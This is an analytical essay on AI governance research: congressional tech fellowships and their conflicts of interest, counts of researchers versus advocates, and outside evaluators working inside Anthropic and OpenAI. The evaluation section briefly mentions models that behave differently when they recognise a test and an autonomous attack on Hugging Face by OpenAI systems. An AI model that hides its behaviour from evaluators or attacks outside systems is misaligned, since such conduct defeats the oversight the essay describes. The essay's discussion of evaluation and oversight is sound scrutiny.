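A three-month fellowship is long enough to write a paper and find out whether one likes the work, but too short to learn a second discipline, as a political scientist would need to do to become a machine-learning engineer. The fellowships therefore work best for people who already know one field well and something of the other, usually from time at a university or a company. The fellowships also need mentors, and GovAI can train researchers because it employs researchers who can mentor them. At least for research training, then, a donor cannot really choose people instead of institutes.

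### Careers after the fellowship

The programmes publish impressive results. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reports that more than 90% of the organisation's alumni work in policy, or 100% counting those in graduate study. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, also gives a retention rate of 100%. TechCongress's figure is only 27%, but it counts only jobs in Congress, while Horizon's includes think tanks. The abolished Presidential Management Fellows programme did nearly as well as Horizon, with 87% of its fellows taking a government post when their two years ended, according to *Congressional Letter*, a defence of the programme.

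None of these figures comes with a comparison group, so they can't show how many of the fellows would have had similar careers anyway. Suppose a hypothetical fellowship has 1,000 applicants for 30 places. Two hundred applicants are determined to work in policy, and 80% of them would be doing so three years later without the fellowship. The other 800 are merely curious, and 20% of them would be. A competent panel picks all 30 fellows from the determined group, and three years later 27 of them, or 90%, work in policy. About 24 would have done so anyway, so the fellowship has added about three people to the field.

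Using the rejected applicants as a comparison group would make the error worse. Of those 970 people, 296 (about 31%) go into policy. The gap of almost 60 percentage points between them and the fellows would suggest that the fellowship made the difference for 18 fellows. This comparison becomes more misleading the better a panel is at recognising commitment, and panels that choose one applicant in 190 can be very selective.

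The example leaves out the work that fellows do during the fellowship, and without it some of the 24 might have entered policy years later or in less useful jobs. Three extra specialists could also be worth the cost if one of them wrote a good law. Still, a donor should not treat a 90% retention rate as the programme's effect.

Horizon also reports that it has placed all its fellows, but this is limited evidence of demand because offices have little reason to refuse a trained employee they don't have to pay. Job offers at the end of a fellowship are stronger evidence, because the host then has to pay. TechCongress reported five moves from fellowships into congressional jobs in December 2025.

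TechCongress is well placed to produce better evidence because its reviewers already score anonymous applications. It could compare the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed. But its cohorts are small, and an evaluator would need about 200 people on each side of the cutoff for a good chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%. TechCongress has placed nearly 140 fellows in a decade, and Horizon will have placed about 115 by the end of its 2026 cohort, so the two would have to pool their results.

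A more specific worry is that fellowships train people for AI companies. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the employers of its alumni, alongside governments, think tanks and universities. Someone who shares Dafoe's view of the work inside companies will count the company jobs as a success, but a donor who wanted to strengthen the government will not.

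In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, TechCongress founder Travis Moore said that the early fellows who went back to the technology industry had done so as leaders "rather than just being a cog in the engineering wheel". Congress still lost them as advisers, though executives who understand Congress may well be useful to the public. Other early fellows stayed in government, including one who became a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department.

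Horizon tries to solve the problem through selection and pay. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that it looked for people willing to live on public salaries and avoided paying enough to attract others. Its standard salary was then $105,000 and has since risen by 24%, to about $130,000. Legislative assistants in the House generally earn far less, so a fellow who takes a permanent job there may face a large pay cut. Horizon has also started a Career Accelerator, which offers financial support to mid-career people who need 3 to 12 months to move into AI policy, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

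Even people who stay may not find a job that uses both their skills. Of the five TechCongress fellows who joined congressional staff in 2025, one became a technical policy adviser to a Senate committee, working on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. Another became a legislative assistant covering labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technology. Small offices need generalists, and a machine-learning specialist in that job might spend only a few hours a week on AI.

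Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* teaches technology to existing congressional staff instead of placing outsiders in government. These staff already know the politics and do not need to find a new job afterwards. They can learn to ask a company good questions, but a course will not enable them to test its model. Zwetsloot himself does not think placing outsiders is enough. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves", because government needs its own permanent experts.

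### Whom a fellow serves

Fellows in Congress work for legislators but someone else pays their salaries, and in October 2023 this arrangement became a public dispute. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon ran the fellowship. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards the risk of an AI catastrophe and away from existing harms, which would benefit leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described the influence as covert, although Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants.

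Horizon answers that its fellows serve their hosts. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" even when it was incubating the programme. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get particular policies. He also said he had found some fellows who came from AI companies to be quite critical of their former employers.

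This is a good answer to the charge that donors direct the fellows' daily work. It addresses selection and training less fully, because a programme that decides which experts are available to an office can influence the advice the office gets without giving any instructions. Horizon denies screening applicants for their views, and some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Its placements are also reasonably balanced between the parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

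The same article revived the dispute after Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe support limits on chip sales to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks may have needed no persuading. The case shows how hard it is for outsiders to trace a fellow's influence on a bill.

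Congress's rules on these conflicts are hard to apply to Horizon. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow paid mainly by a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. Elsewhere the guidance extends the ban to the interests of any outside entity that funds the programme. An AI specialist can work on AI if that entity is Horizon, which has no policy positions, but the ban might cover AI if it is Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundations supplied much of Horizon's early money. The guidance does not settle whether a philanthropist's wish to reduce a danger counts as an "interest". TechCongress states that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget, which is a simple protection against this problem.

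Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest. In earlier testimony to a House committee, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, he addressed the objection that an expert is of little use if she cannot work on her own field. Stretton replied that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". The Senate's guidance gives the same purpose. But the main argument for AI fellowships is that they supply expertise Congress lacks, so their supporters are defending a use that the rules were not designed for.

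The rules were also poorly enforced when POGO last checked. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports on Senate fellows' outside pay from April 2016 to July 2018, and about 14% did not name the source. In one large scientific fellowship programme, only half of the Senate fellows in 2017–18 had filed both required forms. Programmes did not have to reveal their own donors, so a form could truthfully name a non-profit and leave out the companies that funded it. POGO also found that a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society had worked on an energy bill the society endorsed, though it did not accuse the society of using him to manipulate the bill.

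At that time the House required no disclosure. House Ethics Committee guidance lets private organisations sponsor fellows if this gives no "undue advantage to special interests", but nobody could check this without records. POGO asked the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rules and to bar former fellows from lobbying their old offices for a year. It also asked both chambers to put the reporting forms online. Neither chamber appears to have tightened its rules in response to the dispute over Horizon. In June 2026, the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2026) listed fellows under "Staff not employed by the House".

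Stretton and Zwetsloot agree that the best long-term remedy is for the government to employ more experts itself. Congress has taken a small step in that direction. According to TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), two senators used a defence bill to create a fellowship modelled on TechCongress and run jointly with the Department of Defense. This avoids relying on private donors, but the fellows could have a different conflict of interest, because Congress votes on the department's budget and is supposed to oversee it.

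## The view that the shortage is overstated or wrongly described

People who hold the views described so far all assume that the world has too little AI governance research, or too few people who can do it. Two groups of critics disagree. One says that researchers already outnumber the people who could turn their ideas into law. The other says that scholars have combined technical and political analysis for decades, under names that people in AI governance rarely search for.

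### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe made the first argument in May 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group in Washington that urged Congress to regulate the most dangerous AI models. In *We're Not Advertising Enough (Post 3 of 6 on AI Governance)*, which he posted online as Mass_Driver (2025), he estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

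He went through the websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while communications directors and government relations staff counted as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out government employees, technical alignment researchers, most students, professors with no tie to a policy or advocacy group, and people who seemed to oppose any governance of AI. He also left out researchers in Britain, the 22 staff of Epoch AI and his own ten colleagues, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

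Some of these exclusions barely change the ratio. Adding CAIP's ten people to the advocates would lower it to 3.1, and adding Epoch's staff to the researchers would raise it to 4.0. Sorting people by job title matters more, because a policy analyst may spend much of the week briefing congressional aides. Green-Lowe considered a case where researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professional advocates, which leaves the ratio near three to one. If they spent 25% of their time on it and did it equally well, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

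Outsiders cannot check how he sorted people, because he did not publish the list. He explained that some organisations prefer not to be known for worrying about AI catastrophe, and offered to show the list privately to people he trusted. He also had a stake in the result, which he disclosed. Most of the large donors to AI safety had refused to fund CAIP, and his series of posts began with an appeal for money. CAIP closed within months. A former colleague blamed the closure partly on CAIP's hiring, which had left it short of technical expertise, apparently the same shortage that the other views describe. The colleague also thought the true ratio was closer to five to one.

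A different count suggests that any shortage has shrunk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500 people worked full time on non-technical AI safety in 2025, up from 100 in 2022. But neither count shows how many of these people can do technical-political research. Someone who writes general frameworks for AI policy and someone who can test whether a chip reports its workload accurately would each count as one researcher.

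### Does research work only through advocates?

Green-Lowe argues that support staff should not outnumber the people they support. A surveyor is worth hiring if a thousand builders will use the survey, but two people building a house can't spare one of them to draw maps. In AI governance, he says, the main task is to change AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators can do this directly, advocates persuade them, and drafters write bills for the advocates to promote. He thinks most of the field instead comments on proposals or writes about general questions. His examples include a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction, which mainly recommends more research.

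His arithmetic is sound if research matters only through advocates. Suppose that A advocates and R researchers together achieve

A × (1 + kR) + dR

where 1 is what an advocate achieves without any research, k is the proportion by which each researcher makes every advocate more effective, and d is what a researcher achieves without any advocate. For a fixed total of N people, the best number of researchers is

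N / 2 + (d − 1) / (2k)

Green-Lowe in effect assumes that researchers achieve nothing directly (d = 0), which means they should always be in the minority, however much their work helps advocates. If each researcher made every advocate 1% more effective, the best division of his 258 people would be about 79 researchers and 179 advocates. But if a researcher achieves more directly than an advocate could without research (d > 1), researchers should be in the majority. On the same figures, the division he found would be ideal if d were about 2.5.

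Research can reach decision-makers directly. Companies and governments ask GovAI for advice, academics helped with the EU's code of practice, and DeepMind's staff proposed tests for extreme risks before Google adopted them as policy. Green-Lowe could fairly reply that a company can ignore advice, or weaken a policy it has adopted, unless a law stops it. So d is probably high for research that answers a regulator's question and close to zero for an overview that nobody requested.

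The same people can also do both research and advocacy, as Ashton Carter did when he took Harvard's study of Soviet nuclear weapons to the Senate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues after he left OpenAI, reached Vice President JD Vance. Green-Lowe calls the main text advocacy because it tells a vivid story and puts the supporting research on separate pages. But Kokotajlo's team had to do that research before they could answer a sceptical official's questions.

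### What would the advocates ask for?

Green-Lowe's next post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now (Post 4 of 7 on AI Governance)*, answers people who think it is too early to lobby. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that nobody agreed on how best to respond to advanced AI, but by 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thinks the evidence now justifies firm support. He wants developers to have to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before they release a model that cost a billion dollars. According to *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the summary of his series, he has collected other proposals he calls "orphaned" because nobody has worked them out in detail or promoted them to politicians.

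Even if Congress required audits, auditors would need reliable tests, and Reuel and colleagues found many such tests missing. They also warned that badly designed registration or approval schemes could fail to make products safe while helping large companies keep out smaller ones. This is a good reason to doubt that research is already plentiful. Green-Lowe says he has no complaint about technical AI research, only about the balance between governance research and advocacy. His argument is therefore a reason for donors to fund fewer general frameworks, but hardly any reason to fund less work on audits or verification.

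Readers of the post raised other objections. One said that advocates had already provoked a backlash by working with the Biden administration, which turned Republicans against ideas they had been fairly neutral about. Green-Lowe agreed that this was a mistake and said advocates should seek sponsors from both parties. Another reader doubted that the opposition would last and pointed out that some Republicans in Congress were taking an interest in protecting AI whistleblowers.

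A third reader argued that people who are good at research are seldom good at political persuasion, so moving money from one to the other does not move the talent. This reader had technical research in mind and withdrew the objection when Green-Lowe explained that he meant governance research. But the objection applies to governance research too. Green-Lowe writes that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that researchers rarely have these traits. That makes his plan to move as many academic researchers as possible into advocacy harder to carry out.

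### Older homes for the work

The second group of critics points to research communities that most headcounts of AI governance omit. The youngest is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met in 2018 and now belongs to the main professional society for computer scientists. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists publish there on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and criminal justice. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper appeared there in 2021. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 890 FAccT papers from between 2020 and 2025.

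Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society and technology shape each other, were studying the technical and political sides of arms competition together decades before the first AI governance institutes existed. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie used interviews with engineers to explain why nuclear missiles became so accurate. He concluded that accuracy depended on which branch of the armed forces wanted it and for what kind of war, and was not an automatic result of technical progress. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later argued that designing nuclear weapons requires skills that people learn from one another and cannot fully write down, so a long halt to design and testing could make the weapons harder to build.

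Internet governance scholars study who controls the network's addresses, names and technical standards. Laura DeNardis, who trained as an engineer before taking a doctorate in science and technology studies, showed in *Protocol Politics* (2009) that a new format for internet addresses raised questions about privacy and which institutions would control a scarce resource. Engineers had answered some of those questions before most politicians knew the format existed.

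Independent institutes also do this work. Their output varies a good deal:

- AI Now's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) examines the supply of advanced chips, a favourite subject of AI governance researchers, but concentrates on the market power of the companies that control it.
- Data & Society, in New York, does fieldwork. Its *AI in Context* (2019) looked at farms and grocery shops, and described how much human work goes into making supposedly automatic systems function.
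- The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which the Nuffield Foundation set up, designed an assessment for developers who wanted access to a collection of medical images held by Britain's health service. In 2024 it interviewed specialists about tests of general-purpose AI models and concluded that such tests cannot establish safety by themselves.

Some of these communities include people that AI governance institutes rarely hire. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* includes contributions from the public affairs director of a Canadian performers' union and the head of AI at a company that trains African institutions to use AI.

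Universities have also created such homes. The University of Edinburgh's *AI and Government* describes a research cluster with leaders from the law school, the school of social and political science and the business school. It studies how officials use AI, who controls data and computing power, and what governments can learn from earlier changes such as electrification. Members keep their posts in their own schools, while the cluster organises meetings, policy briefs and joint bids for grants. This arrangement is cheap to run, but the cluster cannot offer anyone a career. Of the twelve researchers on its page, only two work in the School of Informatics, and both are computational social scientists, so the cluster would need help to design a secure chip.

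### An audit and its effect on companies

Two linked studies from these communities show how technical and political analysis can work together. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems, from IBM, Microsoft and China's Face++, misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

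In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini asked whether publicly naming the companies had made them improve their products. They retested the original three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%.

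The conclusion depends on measuring how the systems fail and comparing how companies behave under public pressure. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The three named companies may have been planning better versions anyway. Still, the study measured what companies did after an audit, and anyone proposing audits of frontier models should want that kind of evidence. AVERI, for example, could compare companies before and after it publishes its findings, and include a few unnamed companies from the beginning.

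### What counts as AI governance

The second group mainly argues that the gap looks large only because some people use "AI governance" to mean preventing catastrophe and managing great-power rivalry. Anyone who includes discrimination, workplace surveillance and automated welfare decisions will find far more researchers. Across twelve computing conferences, Roytburg and Miller identified 7,264 authors who had written only on AI ethics, many times the number in Green-Lowe's count.

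Headcounts of AI safety researchers depend on similar choices. In discussions of the 2022 estimate, one participant suggested counting the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, as five people, although it had 21 research fellows, because many of them also worked elsewhere. Another thought that fewer than ten of CSET's researchers worked on safety. These may be reasonable estimates of how many people study catastrophic risk, but they don't give a donor reason to think that hardly anyone studies AI and society.

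The disagreement is also about priorities. Some ethics researchers say that concern about unlikely disasters takes money and attention from people AI is already harming. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too general for an engineer to act on. That reply is unfair to researchers like Raji and Buolamwini, who told companies exactly which errors to fix. The complaint about money is harder to assess, because a donor who cares only about catastrophe might not have funded research on discrimination anyway.

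People who see a real shortage can answer that catastrophic and international questions were neglected. Dafoe's group was still tiny in 2018, and the method of verifying training runs from saved snapshots comes largely from a paper that Yonadav Shavit wrote as a Harvard doctoral student in 2023. MacKenzie's work on missiles could help a treaty's designers ask better questions, but it doesn't provide a method inspectors could use to confirm what 10,000 chips had computed.

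Broadening the definition does not remove the gap either. Reuel and colleagues found that tools were missing for detecting AI-generated media as well as for assessing extreme risks. The critics are right that many more people have relevant skills than the usual counts include, but they have not shown that these people had already answered the questions that new AI laws and agreements raise.

### A shortage or a division?

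If the knowledge exists but the communities rarely talk, donors should fund introductions and joint projects before new institutes. Roytburg and Miller offer the most detailed evidence of such a division. They started with 102,329 papers from the twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They report that 83.1% of links between co-authors were within one community.

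That percentage probably exaggerates the division. The paper describes the links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But someone with only safety papers could not have co-written a paper with someone who had only ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be both. Any links across the divide must therefore involve people with mixed records who were assigned to one side. Co-authors are also labelled partly by the papers they wrote together, which makes them more likely to end up on the same side.

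Other figures in the study suggest more contact. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but this is weak evidence of a fragile connection, because the share was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. The corpus also omits law reviews, political science journals and think tank reports, where much governance research appears.

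A better study would start with research questions instead of keywords. Investigators could take 50 questions from regulators' requests and the catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance, then ask specialists from each community to find the best existing answers in any kind of publication. If nobody found a good answer, that would indicate a shortage of research. If FAccT or STS scholars found answers that AI governance institutes had never cited, the problem would be division between the communities. Reviewers could also read a random sample of about 400 of the 6,442 papers and judge whether each paper's conclusion depended on both technical and political facts. This would estimate the share of papers at these conferences that combine the two, to within about five percentage points.

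Another test would be for several institutes to advertise some technical-political posts in the usual places and others, chosen at random, both there and through FAccT and STS networks. If the wider search attracted many more qualified applicants, the institutes had been looking in too few places. If the posts stayed empty either way, qualified people would be scarce, at least at the salaries on offer.

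Green-Lowe's argument needs different evidence. Researchers and advocates could keep diaries of their work for a few months, so that nobody would have to infer what they do from their job titles. Congressional offices could record why they did not act on AI proposals. More advocacy would help if aides had never heard of most of the proposals, but it would not help much if aides knew about them and the obstacle was that nobody could say how to measure compliance.

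## Whether the research needs access to AI companies

Some questions about AI may lack good answers because the evidence is inside companies that don't publish it, but Wallsten doubts that this matters for the strategic research he wants. He argues that the people who developed nuclear deterrence theory needed to know how destructive the weapons were, how fast they could arrive and what incentives each side had, but did not need enriched uranium. A scholar can likewise study how AI developers compete, or when a treaty would hold, without running anyone's model. Wallsten also sees a risk in access, since an institute that relies on a company's goodwill may drift towards findings the company can accept.

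People who test AI models for a living tend to disagree. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, when the company's staff may already have been using it for months. Apollo's example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development than a pre-release test would have taken place. The danger may also depend on how well the company monitors the model, which nobody can learn by asking the model questions. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

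The nuclear comparison also supports Wallsten's argument less than he thinks. Albert Wohlstetter did not need uranium to study bomber bases, but he needed military secrets, such as the gaps in American radar. For AI, the equivalent facts include how fast the best models are improving and how much of that improvement AI itself produces. Wallsten is probably right that strategists rarely need a model's weights, but they may still need figures that only the company has.

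### Matching questions to evidence

Much governance research needs no private information. Wallsten cites a 2025 study in which Sam Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, lets the chief executive overrule safety decisions. Anyone could establish this by reading the document closely. Anyone could also see that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train models above certain levels of ability without proven safeguards. Most work on chip supply, inspection law and why states break agreements also relies on public sources.

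Other questions require tests. A regulator who wants stricter rules for models that can break into company networks needs to know which ones can. Sometimes ordinary customer access is enough, as it was when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the errors of commercial face-analysis systems. But a public chatbot may refuse to attempt a cyberattack that it could carry out, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. To measure the underlying ability, a tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which companies rarely give to outside researchers.

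Researchers need internal records to answer questions about the company itself, such as how much faster AI has made its research or whether managers delayed a model when a test went badly. Wallsten says that the yearly assessment of safety policies he proposes would require no model weights or training data. That is true, but the assessors would have to know what managers decided, because a published policy shows only what managers were allowed to decide.

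### The British and American government institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models, so that officials would not have to rely on developers' claims about what the models could do. The British institute began with £100 million. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American one, part of the standards agency NIST, had $10 million, which Wallsten calls chronic underfunding.

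Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Secretary called its earlier mission "censorship". Wallsten treats both changes as signs of decline.

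A university could not have run the UK AI Security Institute's recent test of two OpenAI models on its own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models, tested with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. A real, well-guarded network might be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and the institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the new models' cyber abilities.

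Wallsten has a better case if he means that the institute's scope has narrowed. Ministers wanted to keep its cyber testing, so success there is weak evidence about the subjects they dropped. After February 2025, the institute would have been a less suitable employer for a researcher who studied discrimination by AI systems. But a narrower remit is different from decline, and the institute seems to have become more capable within its remit.

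He is more accurate about the American institute, although he exaggerates when he says its mission changed completely from safety to deregulation. The Commerce Department kept it responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and found the Chinese models weaker and less secure. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no special access. The comparison shows that the renamed institute can still do technical work, but not how well it can examine a company's private models.

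An executive order of June 2026 promised the US government much more access, calling for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

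Researchers have learned little from the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. But outsiders also need to know which tests officials use and what result would stop a release. Without that information, they can't judge whether the government had good reason to withdraw a model, and scholars can't work out how to improve the procedure.

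### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Some non-profit evaluators now work inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had started. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see what it can't publish and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

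Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a clear improvement on the terms of an earlier METR review of part of the company's August report, which Anthropic had the right to block altogether (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

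METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under greater access, came out very differently. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's frequent redactions therefore kept more from readers than its veto, which it never used. The outcomes probably differed because the earlier reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team had seen far more that a competitor would like to know.

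METR did the work between August and October with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

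Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of their evidence was an index that combines many test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

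An outsider could have built a similar index from released models. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. These data made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer, but an outsider would have had even less evidence.

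The clearest benefit of access came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described the gain in research speed from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report gave readers much less reason to suspect this.

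In an earlier case, access improved the argument but did not change the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey used to support the claim was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

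### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman made a promise like Amodei's in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Their terms vary, and so do Anthropic's and OpenAI's:

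| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but may redact non-public information. METR may say where this affected its findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and discussions with approved employees | Two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
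| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text. OpenAI may request redactions, and results about internal-only models must stay private |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of a model from the largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish |

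Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more information. Transluce is allowed to report which requests OpenAI refused, but not to publish results about internal-only models. This ban is a serious limitation, because the case for working inside a company depends largely on studying what models do before release. However, the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least a few people outside the company's management will read it.

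*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip. But an employee may be the only source for the fact that a safety check failed, and OpenAI would then decide whether the public could hear about it.

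NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes further objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators discover questions they hadn't thought to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

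Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential. That right is valuable because readers can discount a report if they know what its writers could not see. But it is a poor substitute for the evidence, because readers who know that a redaction affected a conclusion still can't tell whether the conclusion was right.

### Can a company's guest be a check on it?

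Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time, which a bank cannot do with its supervisor.

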